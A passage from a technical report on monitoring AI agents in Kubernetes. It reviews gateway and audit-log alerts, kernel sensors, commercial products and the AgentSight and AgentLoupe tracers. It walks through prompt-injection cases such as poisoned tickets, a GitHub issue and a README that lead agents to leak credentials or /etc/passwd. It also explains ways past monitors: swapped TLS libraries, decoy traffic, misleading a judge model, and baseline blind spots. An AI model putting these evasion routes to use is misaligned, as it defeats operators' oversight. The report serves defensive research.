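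It would also contain any passwords or customer details that appeared in the results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which standardises how programs record model calls, warns that recorded messages are likely to include sensitive information. Podala Narasimha wants log tools to remove keys and personal data before returning anything, which would help here too. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of August 21, so a detection rule that relies on the current field names may need rewriting.

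The agent starts much of the trace, and in this design an attacker may control the agent. An attacker who controls the agent's process could reuse the trace identifier of a legitimate task or omit the identifier. Google Cloud's recommended sampling setting follows the caller's decision on whether to record a trace, so the attacker would make that decision. The identity that the gateway authenticated is a safer starting point for an investigation.

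### Alerts from audit logs and refused calls

Podala Narasimha treats detection as a backstop. A table matching threats to defences lists monitoring as a primary control against malicious generated code and agents that uncontrollably repeat an action, but only as a supporting one against injection, tool misuse and data theft.

One set of alerts uses the audit log, filtered by agent identity. The monitor builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and raises an alert on a new verb, a new namespace or an unusual rate of requests. For example, an agent that has only read pods and logs in `prod-payments` would trigger an alert if it created a role in another namespace. Commercial sensors use more elaborate baselines. The scale-to-zero request might not trigger any of these alerts if the agent often scales services in that namespace, because only the replica count would be new. An agent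 responding to a real incident in a namespace it hadn't worked in before would cause a false alarm.

The filter has to include the tool servers' accounts, since in this design they make the requests. When an agent changes a Deployment, the object that manages copies of a service, Kubernetes' own controllers create or remove the pods under their own identities, so the filtered log shows the request but not all of its effects. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to link a request to its effects. It reports a total of 1,155 runs of 238 kinds of action on a three-machine cluster. Even creating a Deployment, one of the most common actions, produced a bulky log entry each time. As a cluster grows, the volume makes related entries harder to link, and the logs take more space and processing.

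Another set of alerts comes from the gateway, where Podala Narasimha calls a spike in refused calls a strong signal of an injection attempt in progress. This is plausible, because an attacker who doesn't know the policy has to guess what it permits, but there are no figures to support it. Refusals can also happen without an attacker. Shah found that models attempt dangerous things even with harmless cloud logs, and a faulty policy also causes refusals. The example policy would refuse every restart in a test namespace. An attacker who asks only for permitted calls would cause no refusals.

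Repeated refusals can also trip a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. Several failed repairs of the same object, or a change that doesn't improve the problem behind the original alert, can trip it too. Podala Narasimha considers runaway repairs the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

### Tetragon and Falco

The gateway and the audit log cannot track what a script does once it is running, so the design adds sensors in the kernel. Falco comes with rules for many events, such as unexpected shells, network connections and file writes. Its shell alerts would be of limited use for an agent that runs commands all day.

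Podala Narasimha uses Tetragon for a narrower rule. Scripts that an agent writes run in a sandbox, a disposable pod that should contain no service account token. Tetragon kills any process there that opens a file in a directory where Kubernetes or Amazon's cloud normally places tokens. False alarms should be rare, because no legitimate script in the sandbox needs a token. The alert would include the process and the file, but someone would still have to find out which task started the script and what the agent had read.

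This rule may conflict with the design's sandboxing. Podala Narasimha runs sandboxes under gVisor or Kata Containers to make it harder for a script to attack the host machine. gVisor handles a container's system calls in a separate program, and Kata gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a sensor in the host's kernel may not directly detect which files a script opens. An operator who combines the Tetragon rule with either sandbox would have to check that the rule still fires.

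### Disabling the agent

Podala Narasimha calls for a single, rehearsed action that disables an agent. This action revokes or replaces the agent's service account and cloud credentials, scales the agent to zero, cuts off its network with a quarantine policy and ends its sessions at the gateway. Revoking the identity should be enough to stop further changes even if the pod keeps running, because every route to the cluster requires that identity. The admission rule also forbids agents from changing their own namespace, so an agent could not use its own account to restart itself.

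None of this reverses what the agent has already done. If checkout is down, someone has to scale it up again. The design makes recovery easier by sending most changes through a code repository, where a reviewer approves them and earlier versions remain available. Stored memory has to be handled separately, because an injected note could influence the replacement agent. Podala Narasimha recommends memory stores that operators can restore to an earlier point.

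Scaling the agent to zero also deletes its pod. If that pod held the only copy of the message history, the best evidence of what the agent read is lost. Isolating the pod from the network first would preserve it for inspection.

### Permitted actions that still do harm

A policy can block arguments known to be bad, but it cannot ensure that a permitted action is wise. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that an allowed restart may still be wrong, and that a compromised agent can write misleading summaries or propose subtly harmful code changes. People then have to catch these problems, and they get tired of approving requests. They would see material like the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs.

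The route through the code repository also avoids some automatic checks. The example policy lets an agent propose any change in an approved repository, whatever its content. If the change scales checkout to zero and a reviewer accepts it, a deployment program applies it under the program's own identity, which the example admission rule does not cover.

The agent has to send its context to the model provider, so any customer details in that context leave the cluster through a permitted address. To protect these details, Podala Narasimha relies on contracts, rules about where providers store data, and keeping sensitive material out of the context. A network rule based on the provider's address also cannot distinguish the operator's account from another customer's account at the same provider. The example network rule also lets the agent look up any domain name, and attackers can hide small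 amounts of data in such lookups.

The design keeps credentials in the tool servers because, Podala Narasimha argues, an agent cannot leak a secret it has never seen. The pod-log attack on the operator's token is a counterexample, because the agent could make the tool server send the token without seeing it. The design also blocks tool servers from contacting arbitrary outside addresses, which should help in such a case.

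### Experiments still to be done

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attack success, detection or overhead, and the claim that an attacker must defeat three independent barriers rests on analysis alone. The first proposed experiment is a prompt injection benchmark for Kubernetes, modelled on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that pairs ordinary user tasks with injected ones. It would place injections in logs, events, annotations, configuration objects, tickets and tool descriptions. Researchers would measure how often the attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still does without defences, with prompt defences only, with each layer alone and with the full design.

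A bypass test would check whether the barriers are independent. For each barrier, the tester would switch off the ones before it and see whether it prevents the harm on its own. In the scale-to-zero example, the tester would disable the gateway's rule and send the request through the tool server to see whether the admission rule covers the tool server's account.

One of the remaining two experiments would measure the delay the gateway adds to each call, the time needed to start a sandbox, and how much scripts slow down inside it. The other would count approval requests and record how long people take to answer them, as a rough measure of fatigue.

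The list has no experiment on the alerts themselves. An attack success rate measures how often attacks get past the barriers, but an operator also needs to know how many attacks raised an alert, how quickly, and how often harmless work raised one. A benchmark that combined SREGym's live clusters with the injected logs from Shah's test, and recorded every alert, would show whether a burst of refusals is as strong a signal as Podala Narasimha expects.

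## Commercial sensors that watch prompts and workloads in clusters

Several security companies sell products that raise alerts about AI agents in clusters. Some inspect the text that passes between an agent and its model, others watch what the agent's container does, and the companies increasingly try to link the two. The companies document in some detail what their products record, but publish much less about how often the alerts are correct.

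### Prompts and responses in CrowdStrike's sensor

The security company CrowdStrike has extended its sensor for Kubernetes clusters to capture prompts and responses. Tech Jacks Solutions' security briefing *Prompt Injection Reaches Production* (2026) reported the release on May 14. According to CrowdStrike's post *Falcon AIDR Detects Threats at the Prompt Layer in Kubernetes AI Applications*, the sensor records calls in OpenAI's format, which many other model providers also accept. It passes them to Falcon AIDR, which looks for injected instructions, leaked data and breaches of company policy. The operator doesn't have to change the application or send its traffic through a proxy. The post doesn't explain how the sensor reads encrypted model traffic, though researchers have done this with eBPF.

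In CrowdStrike's example, the attack is in the user's request, but the sensor should also pick up injected text that a tool returns from a log or ticket, since CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview* lists tool results as possible contents of a model request. A sensor that captured both the request and the model's response would record the injected line and the tool call that followed it, even if the agent's developers kept no message history.

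The effects of the call are in other records. CrowdStrike says its container sensor can block some follow-on activity, such as an attempt to escape from the container. It also says analysts can use its log-search product to correlate prompt alerts with identity and container records, but the company doesn't specify in its post which identifier links a prompt to a later process or API request. Without a shared identifier, analysts would have to match them by time and pod.

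CrowdStrike's *AIDR Overview* lists detectors for malicious prompts, known bad addresses, suspicious tool descriptions, credentials, personal data and mentions of competitors. All of them examine content, and none compares a tool call with what the user asked for. For example, a call that scales a checkout service to zero contains no credential or known bad address. Unless the operator had written a custom pattern for that call, only the log line that led to it could trigger a detector.

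Falcon AIDR can also take data from other collectors, some of which capture tool calls directly. The documentation is frank about their gaps.

| Collector | What it can inspect | Documented gap | Can it block a tool call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs | Model responses and the context of subagents | Yes |
| Copilot Studio | Tool names and parameters | The user's prompt and the conversation history, when it decides whether to block | Yes |
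| MCP proxy | Tool descriptions, inputs and outputs | Prompts and model responses | Yes |
| OpenTelemetry | Model inputs and outputs that an application reports | Enforcement of any kind | No |

The second and third collectors could stop a call with a forbidden argument, but neither has the user's request to compare the call with. CrowdStrike's list doesn't include the container sensor, so it is unclear whether the sensor can block a prompt or only report it.

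According to CrowdStrike's documentation, Falcon AIDR applies its policies to traffic from seven commercial gateways, so a proxy can pass text to the same detector that a container sensor uses. This undercuts another claim in CrowdStrike's post, that proxies cannot reliably recognise malicious prompts because they don't interpret the meaning of the text. The better argument for the container sensor is that it may capture traffic that someone forgot to route through a gateway.

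SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) describes Falcon Guardian, launched in September, as the expanded successor to Falcon AIDR. It focuses mainly on employees' devices, but a CrowdStrike executive quoted in Channel Insider's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian Secures Autonomous AI Agents* said it also covers containers.

### ARMO's poisoned support ticket

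ARMO sells a cluster security product built on the open-source project Kubescape. Ben Naim (2026), in *AI-Aware Threat Detection for Cloud Workloads*, explains the company's approach through an imagined attack. An agent reads support tickets, looks up a few fields in a table of tickets and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. After weeks of this, a customer submits a ticket with a hidden instruction. In less than thirty seconds, the agent queries a table of customers' personal data that it has never used before and uploads the results to an address it has never contacted.

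The scenario is an illustration, so the table shows what Ben Naim expects each source to contribute.

| Source of signals | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Kernel, through eBPF | A connection to a new address, a lookup of a new domain and an unusual volume of database reads |
| Container | A rise in outgoing traffic, but the same program image and the same processes as before |
| Kubernetes control plane | Nothing, because the agent's permissions did not change and it made no call to the Kubernetes API |
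| Application | The ticket's text, the database tool call, the table it queried and the upload |
| Cloud account | Perhaps some supporting identity and API records |

Kernel signals would show a change, but a legitimate ticket could also require the agent to contact a new address. The reason for the change would be in the application records, which contain the ticket and name the table. Ben Naim concludes that only the application layer provides a full account of what happened.

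The scenario makes detection fairly easy for that layer, because both the table and the address are new. An injection that copied other customers' tickets from the usual table into the usual summary would involve no new table or address. Even when a sensor captures the ticket's text, a detector may not recognise it as an attack, as Pasquini and colleagues showed by planting false explanations. The list of sources also leaves out the database, whose log could record the query and whose access rules could have denied the agent the personal data.

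In another of Ben Naim's scenarios, a coding agent writes a script that reads its service account token, explores the cluster and leaves a program on a disk that other pods share. Kernel and container sensors would be much more useful against this attack, since they could report the script reading the token, the new process and the unfamiliar program. But if an attacker slowly corrupted an agent's memory over many sessions, these sensors would detect nothing until the agent opened a connection for the attacker. Ben Naim considers this the hardest case, and expects that only long-term monitoring of the agent's behaviour would give an earlier warning.

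ARMO says its product combines the signals from the ticket attack into one written account. Ben Naim estimates that an analyst would otherwise spend 30 to 45 minutes piecing together two or three separate alerts. The company also says customers report cutting investigation time by over 90%, but it gives no data to support the figure. According to the written account, the ticket triggered the query, but the order of events alone is not enough to prove that.

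ARMO's product documentation page *Threat Detection* covers less than the scenario does. Its listed rules detect unexpected processes, files, system calls and domains, as well as known signs of attack such as cryptocurrency miners. The rule for unexpected domains would probably catch the upload. None of the listed rules covers prompts, tool calls or database tables, so the evidence for those functions is Ben Naim's description. One rule reports any use of a Kubernetes client, which could produce many alerts for an operations agent that runs kubectl all day.

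### Baselines of normal behaviour

Many of these alerts depend on a learned baseline. In its simplest form, a baseline is the set of everything a workload did during a learning period, and the sensor raises an alert for any later event outside that set. ARMO's sensor records file access, network connections and system calls for up to 24 hours by default, stores them in a profile and compares later activity with it. Check Point's *Kubernetes Runtime Protection* describes a similar method, also with a 24-hour default, that learns which processes a group of pods runs and which domains it contacts. According to CNCF's *Announcing Kubescape 4.0* (2026), detection rules in the open-source Kubescape 4.0 can use such profiles directly.

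The rule e ∉ B has two weaknesses. If an attack happens during the learning period, its actions become part of B. And once a legitimate action is in B, the same action raises no alert when it is part of an attack.

In *Prompt Injection Through Tool Output Is Two Events (Your Screens Read One)*, Hirschberg (2026), ARMO's chief technology officer, applies the idea to tool calls. The paper points out that a filter reading a tool result may find ordinary content, while a check on the next call finds a permitted operation. Hirschberg proposes flagging a call made in the same turn as the result if it has a destination, path or argument that the agent has never used before. This would catch the upload in the ticket scenario but miss an injected call that repeats an earlier, requested one, such as scaling the same test service to zero.

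Ben Naim argues in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data* (2026) that baselines may also never stabilize. A sensor that needs 24 hours to learn a pod's normal behaviour cannot finish if pods last four hours. Kubernetes replaces pods whenever a team releases new software, demand changes or the cloud provider takes back a cheap machine. An agent's behaviour also varies with each prompt, so a day of observation covers only some of what it may legitimately do. New models, tools and instructions change what counts as normal. Teams that release frequently get a burst of alerts each time and learn to ignore them.

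Ben Naim repeats the ticket attack on a twelve-minute-old pod, one of ten that a new release has just created. A sensor that profiles each pod separately marks the upload as low-confidence new behaviour, alongside similar alerts from the other nine. ARMO instead attaches the profile to the Deployment or the service account, which outlives any one pod. The new pod therefore starts with weeks of history, and the sensor can report that no pod in this Deployment has ever queried the table or contacted the address.

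ARMO and Check Point both profile groups of pods, which works well for short-lived pods but helps less with varied prompts and frequent releases. According to ARMO's documentation, an updated application, typically one with a new container image, gets a new profile, which the product compares with the old one. The comparison can reveal a new process or address, but someone still has to decide whether the release explains it. A team can also change an agent's instructions or switch to another model without changing the image. ARMO says it tracks which models and tools a workload actually uses, which would help an analyst connect a change in behaviour to a release. Sharing a service account among several agents can cause a different problem, because behaviour that is normal for one agent then counts as normal for all of them.

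Ben Naim claims that detection works from the first system call of the first pod in a new Deployment. Fixed rules, such as one for a known malicious address, can work that early, but a rule that flags behavior "never seen before in this Deployment" cannot, because a new Deployment has no history. As a partial solution, ARMO describes learning a profile in a test cluster and applying it in production, but the profile would be only as complete as the test traffic.

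Ben Naim also recommends judging sequences of actions instead of single events. An agent may often read from a database and often send data out, so reading a sensitive table and then sending data to an outside address may be more suspicious together than either is alone. In the ticket example, however, a baseline that recorded table names and addresses would have flagged each event separately. Sequences should matter more when each step is already in the baseline.

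CrowdStrike is also adding baselines. Its autumn release overview (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a system that learns the normal behaviour of each agent and its owner and flags deviations even when they break no policy. CrowdStrike describes the function in the present tense in one part of the overview and in the future tense in another, and advises customers to base decisions on features that are already available.

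### Datadog's test of one injection

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has published a demonstration of a prompt injection. In *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki asked an agent to read and summarise an issue, or bug report, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issue contained a hidden instruction to call a second tool, which returned a dummy credential, and to include that credential in the reply. Matsuzaki ran the attack against two agent architectures and described neither as running on Kubernetes.

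The first used Amazon Bedrock Agents, where Amazon runs the agent loop. The developer controls only the functions that carry out tool calls, and these functions receive the current call's arguments but not the conversation. Matsuzaki therefore put Amazon's content check on the tools' output. The check detected the dummy credential when the second tool returned it, but the model had already followed the injected instruction by then.

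In the second architecture, the developer ran the loop and could at any point send the full conversation to Datadog's own checking service, AI Guard. It made six checks.

| What AI Guard checked | Verdict | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Safe | 1.83 s |
| Call to read the issue | Safe | 1.88 s |
| Text of the issue | Unsafe: indirect prompt injection | 1.46 s |
| Call to fetch the credential | Unsafe: data exfiltration | 2.16 s |
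| Returned credential | Unsafe: sensitive data and injection | 1.56 s |
| Final answer | Unsafe: data exfiltration and jailbreak | 1.55 s |

Neither set of checks stopped anything, because Matsuzaki had switched off blocking to follow the attack to its end. With blocking on, Amazon's check should have kept the credential out of the answer, and AI Guard should have removed the issue's text before it reached the model. AI Guard had the whole conversation, including the injected text, when it evaluated the later call for the credential, so the demonstration doesn't show whether it would have flagged the call if the injection had been harder to recognise.

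Matsuzaki argues from the comparison that a check's position matters as much as its logic. That is plausible, since only the second architecture could judge a tool call in context before running it. But the two runs also used different detectors, one of which Datadog sells, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

For teams that don't want every check at once, Matsuzaki suggests starting with checks on tool outputs and the final answer. This suits an agent whose worst mistake is to reveal a secret in a reply. For an agent that can delete a workload, the check before the tool call matters more, because the workload could already be deleted by the time the agent writes its answer.

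The delays would also add up in a cluster. The six checks took 10.4 seconds in total. At the average delays in this demonstration, checking both the call and the result adds about 3.5 seconds per tool use. Agents in *SREGym* ran 19 to 28 read commands before making a first change, so the checks would add between one and two minutes of delay during an outage.

### Detection rates and false alarms

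On a product page, CrowdStrike advertises 99% detection of prompt attacks in 100 milliseconds or less. AppSec Santa's *CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR*, a product review, repeats the 99% but gives a delay of under 30 milliseconds, and calls it "a vendor figure, not an independent benchmark". CrowdStrike's Kubernetes post, Ben Naim's two articles and Datadog's demonstration cite no independent test that reports both a detection rate and a false positive rate. Ben Naim mentions that ARMO's product traced a real attack on a decoy cluster, but the attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software, and no AI agent was involved.

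A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Suppose a cluster's agents read 100,000 tool results a day, and ten of them contain an injection. A detector that catches 99% of attacks will almost certainly find at least nine of the ten. If it also flags 1% of harmless results, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, about half the alarms would be real.

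Datadog's demonstration shows that AI Guard had access to the relevant text and calls and could flag one plainly worded attack. Its two "safe" verdicts on harmless steps are far too few to estimate a false positive rate. Success on a GitHub issue also does not ensure success on logs. In Shah's test, filters missed nearly every attack in logs because of the log format.

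## AgentSight: matching model traffic to system activity

CrowdStrike and ARMO both say their products can connect a prompt to what a container did next, but they publish little about how. AgentSight, an open-source monitoring tool released in August 2025, has a published method. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is tidying up code, reads a malicious page while searching for documentation, and then adds a backdoor to the code. The application's log shows a successful call to run a script, and a kernel sensor shows a shell writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but an investigator could not tell from either one that a harmless request had turned into an attack.

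AgentSight collects both kinds of record and joins them. It observes the agent from outside, at the connection to the model and at the kernel, a method that Zheng and colleagues call boundary tracing. They argue that system calls and network protocols change much more slowly than agent software, so a monitor that relies on them should keep working when developers rewrite the agent.

### Reading model traffic at the encryption library

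Most agents contact their model over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, so a network sensor cannot read the messages. However, the text is readable inside the agent's process just before the encryption library encrypts a request and just after it decrypts a reply. OpenSSL, a widely used library, does this with the functions `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to both functions and copies the text as it passes through. Replies often arrive in small pieces while the model is still generating them, so a separate program reassembles the pieces.

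Like CrowdStrike's sensor, this method needs no proxy and no change to the agent. An agent usually sends its whole context to the model at every step, so each captured request should include the user's question and any log text the agent has read so far.

The method works only if the monitor can find the library's functions. eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), from the project that develops AgentSight, reports that an update to Claude Code broke the standard approach. Older versions used a shared copy of OpenSSL. The new version was a single program with BoringSSL built in and all the function names removed, so standard tools could not locate the functions they needed to monitor. According to the tool's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, AgentSight can now find the built-in library if AgentSight starts Claude Code. The boundary was therefore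 less stable than Zheng and colleagues had expected, at least for model traffic.

The documentation also says that AgentSight cannot use eBPF to capture model traffic from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and reads Cursor's session files instead. Those files are useful for finding out why a task failed, but they are weaker evidence of an attack because the agent's own software wrote them.

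*Connection Escrow* (2026) describes a different system for agents in pods. Its probe reads traffic at the same point and works with OpenSSL, BoringSSL and Go's built-in encryption, but the Rustls library would need a separate probe. The probe captures at most 16 KiB of each write, so a monitor with that limit could miss an injected line deep in a long log.

Monitoring at the encryption library can be bypassed, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in calling the boundaries tamper-proof. As *Connection Escrow* points out, an attacker who controls the agent's code can supply a different library, or send a decoy through the monitored function while the real data leaves another way. An injection that only changes the model's behavior leaves the agent's code intact, so the monitor should still capture the conversation. But the injected text may lead the agent to run a program with its own encryption,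 in which case the monitor might record where the data went but not what it was.

### Following the agent's process tree

A second set of eBPF programs records new processes, the files they open and the network connections they make. A busy machine produces too many of these events to analyse, so AgentSight builds the agent's process tree as new processes start, and a filter in the kernel passes on only events from the agent and its descendants. A filter that watched for particular commands would miss any others the agent used.

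AgentSight's coverage in a cluster depends on where the tool server runs. If the agent starts it as a child process, the tool server and every `kubectl` command it runs belong to the agent's process tree, so AgentSight could record the diverted connection in the attack on the operator's token, even on a laptop. If the tool server runs in its own pod, as in Podala Narasimha's design, it is outside the tree. AgentSight would record the agent's connection to the gateway but none of the tool server's activity.

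The model traffic partly fills this gap. If an agent fetches a Secret through a tool server, the agent's next request to the model includes the Secret's contents, which AgentSight can read. This would give AgentSight evidence of a fetch it did not observe, but also a copy of the Secret.

### Three signals for matching

To connect a model's reply to the events that follow it, AgentSight uses three signals:

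- **Process ancestry:** the process that acted descends from the agent.
- **Closeness in time:** the action came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Shared text:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the arguments of a later system call.

Suppose the model's reply contains a request to run a script called `collect.sh`, and 200 milliseconds later a shell that the agent started opens a file of that name. All three signals agree, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A request to run `make`, which compiles a program, is harder to match. The compiler may open hundreds of files over several minutes, long after the time window has closed, and none of their names appear in the model's reply. Ancestry could still connect those files to `make`, and so to the reply, but Zheng and colleagues do not explain how AgentSight weighs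 the signals when they disagree.

Each signal has weaknesses in the clusters this report describes. If a person has to approve a command, it will usually start well after the half-second window. When several agents run under one parent process, two replies can arrive within the same window, and ancestry may not separate them. Text matching can produce false matches, since many programs open a file called `config.yaml`, and it can miss real ones when a script assembles an address at run time that never appears in the reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that similar text can only suggest that two events involve the same file. It also criticises AgentSight for losing track of actions that happen hours later or outside the process tree.

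Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but elsewhere they call the linking heuristic. "Heuristic" is more accurate. The signals are good evidence that a reply led to an action, but the paper does not report how many matches were correct or incorrect.

Even a perfect match would show only that the model's reply led to the command, not that the injected text led to the reply. The model might have chosen the same command without the injection. Shah found that models issued dangerous commands after reading harmless logs. AgentSight leaves it to a second language model to judge whether the injection led to the reply.

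### A second model as judge

AgentSight writes the joined events to a structured log and puts it in a prompt that tells another model to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written explanation and a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues chose a model over fixed rules because it might detect attacks that nobody had described in advance.

The judge can use information that cluster records lack. For example, the captured model traffic would show whether an engineer had asked the agent to scale a test service to zero, so a capable judge should be able to tell a requested call from an identical injected one.

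But the judge also reads text that the attacker wrote. A log line that gives a plausible false cause for an outage, like those Pasquini and colleagues planted, might persuade the judge as well as the agent. Zheng and colleagues don't test this. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) classify AgentSight as a system whose decisions injected text could alter. They built a rival system, so they have a reason to stress AgentSight's weaknesses, but the concern follows directly from AgentSight's design.

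The judge runs in the background because its analysis takes time and costs money. An alert may therefore arrive after the data has left. Unless the judge runs on the operator's own machines, the operator also has to send it a trace that may contain passwords or customer details.

### One injection test

To test detection, Zheng and colleagues asked a software development agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page where a hidden instruction presented a harmful command as a necessary build step. The agent read `/etc/passwd`, which lists the accounts on a Linux machine, and sent it to an outside server.

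AgentSight captured the chain from the page visit to the transfer. It recorded 521 events and merged them into 37 before passing them to the second model. That model returned a high-confidence attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

The result shows that the whole chain can work, including the join between a web page's text and a network connection. It is weak evidence of how well AgentSight would do in general, because one attack is too few to give a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues report no set of harmless sessions from which to calculate a false positive rate. They also do not name the judging model or give its exact score. This was probably an easy case, since an agent building a C project has no obvious reason to send the machine's account list to a stranger. An operations agent that restarts a service because of a misleading log line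 would be harder to judge, because restarting services is part of its job.

The paper's other two case studies concern performance. In one, the judge identified an agent that kept repeating a failing web search. In the other, six coding agents working together produced 3,153 events even after merging, about 85 times as many as the injection test. Zheng and colleagues used that trace to find delays between the agents, but they did not test whether the judge could find an attack in a trace that large.

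### Overhead

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without it. Bao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a newer version of Claude Code, different test material and five runs.

| Task | Without AgentSight, 2025 | With AgentSight, 2025 | Overhead, 2025 | Overhead measured by Bao and colleagues, 2026 |
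|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The advertised figure of less than 3% is an average over the tasks, and both sets of measurements average 2.9%. Neither paper reports how much the runs varied. A model's response time can easily change by a few per cent between runs, so the differences between tasks may be mostly noise. It still seems safe to conclude that monitoring adds little to completion time, especially since Bao and colleagues had no stake in making AgentSight look fast. However, the measurements cover only completion time, and neither paper reports what the second model's analysis costs or how long it takes.

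### A larger test of combined evidence

A later study, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea behind AgentSight on a much larger scale, but did not test AgentSight itself. It recorded 4,047 agent sessions, each in its own container. The attacks included injected files and web pages, tampered tool servers and harmful requests from users. For each session, the study kept application evidence (the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript) and a trace of system calls.

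Detectors then received one kind of evidence or both. The scores below are the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen malicious session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The attacks in each test came from a family that was not in the detector's training data or examples.

| Detector | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
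|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, given a prompt | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B, given a prompt | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B, given a prompt | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

The first three rows are closest to AgentSight's judge. Two of the three models did best with both kinds of evidence, which supports AgentSight's premise. The trained Llama model did much better with kernel evidence alone, so adding more text to a judge's prompt can also worsen its results. The prompted models had 14 labelled example sessions, and without them their scores on the combined evidence fell by 8 to 21 percentage points. AgentSight's paper does not mention giving its judge any examples.

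The value of each layer depended on the attack. When a tool secretly copied credentials into a log, the average score across ten detectors was 0.586 with application evidence and 0.976 with kernel evidence, because the theft never appeared in the transcript. For an attack that only manipulated text the agent retrieved, the average was 0.906 with application evidence and 0.703 with kernel evidence. These averages come from an easier test, in which the detectors had already seen attacks of the same kind. Falco's default rules, which use only system calls, scored 0.572 on unfamiliar attacks, barely better than guessing.

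An AUROC of 0.829 would still mean many false alarms in a cluster where almost every session is harmless. The study also avoided AgentSight's hardest problem, because each session ran in its own container, so every recorded system call belonged to a known session, and the detectors judged whole sessions after they had ended. King and colleagues describe matching system calls to individual tool calls as a harder problem, which they leave open.

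### Running AgentSight in a cluster

Neither AgentSight's paper nor the main documentation page for version 1.0.29 reports a test in Kubernetes. The documentation describes a developer running the tool locally, around a single agent. AgentSight can monitor agents in Docker containers, but its eBPF probes need root privileges, and running AgentSight itself in a container requires privileged access to the host. In a cluster, operators would have to grant this access on every machine where agents run, and many security teams would hesitate to give it to a tool that also reads decrypted traffic.

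Operators would also need to change how AgentSight stores recordings. By default, it saves each one as a database file in the directory where the operator started it, and eunomia-bpf warns that recordings can contain prompts, replies and network addresses. An agent with write access to that directory might be able to delete the evidence, and a file inside a pod could be lost when the pod is deleted. The newer version can also export captured model calls in OpenTelemetry's format, which would let an operator store them alongside a gateway's traces. The documentation page does not explain how to match those calls to the gateway's records or to the Kubernetes audit log.

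A different product is also called AgentSight. Alibaba Cloud's *How to use AgentSight* describes an eBPF tool that tracks agents' token use and keeps an audit record of their activity, but it does not describe detecting prompt injection.

The open-source AgentSight reports what happened but does not block anything, so in the injection test the file had already left the machine by the time it reported the attack. Its lead author has since worked on a system that can stop actions in the kernel. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents that system as a complement to monitoring tool calls. An operator who uses AgentSight alone needs another way to stop an attack, such as the gateway rules in Podala Narasimha's design.

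## AgentLoupe: tracing actions that happen later or in another process

An agent that follows an injected instruction may cause harm later, through another process. For example, it can write a script and schedule it with cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled jobs. When cron starts the script an hour later, the agent may have already exited. Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe, an eBPF monitor from October 2026, to trace such an action back to the conversation that led to it.

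AgentSight's matching works badly here. The script's process descends from cron, not from the agent, so AgentSight's filter drops its events. Collecting events from the whole machine would capture them, but ancestry would still not connect them to the agent. Extending the half-second time window to an hour would include many unrelated events.

The script file connects the agent to the later process because the agent wrote it and a process that cron started ran it. AgentLoupe uses this connection by attaching a label to the file.

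### How a label spreads

AgentLoupe reads model traffic at the encryption library, as AgentSight does. Its eBPF program identifies prompts and responses by searching each message for keywords, which appear near the start in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, the program labels the sending thread with a new number. It then passes the label on at specific events.

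| Event | What receives the label |
|---|---|
| A labelled process starts another process | The new process |
| A labelled process writes a file | The file's inode, the kernel's own record of the file, which stays the same when someone renames it |
| A process opens or executes a labelled file | That process |
| A labelled process connects or sends data over a network | The connection |
| A process receives data from a labelled connection | That process |

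In the cron example, the label passes from the agent to the script, then to the process that runs the script, and then to any connection that process opens. Each event record includes its label, so an analyst can list all events with the same label without guessing which ones belong together.

Bao and colleagues call these associations definitive. They are stronger evidence than closeness in time, but they show only possible influence, because a process receives a file's label when it opens the file, even if it ignores the contents. The label also cannot show whether the scheduled job came from the user's request or an injected line, since both would be part of the same conversation. AgentLoupe leaves that judgment to a second model, which takes the trace as input and outputs a threat level, a confidence score and the supporting events.

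### Why labels cannot spread freely

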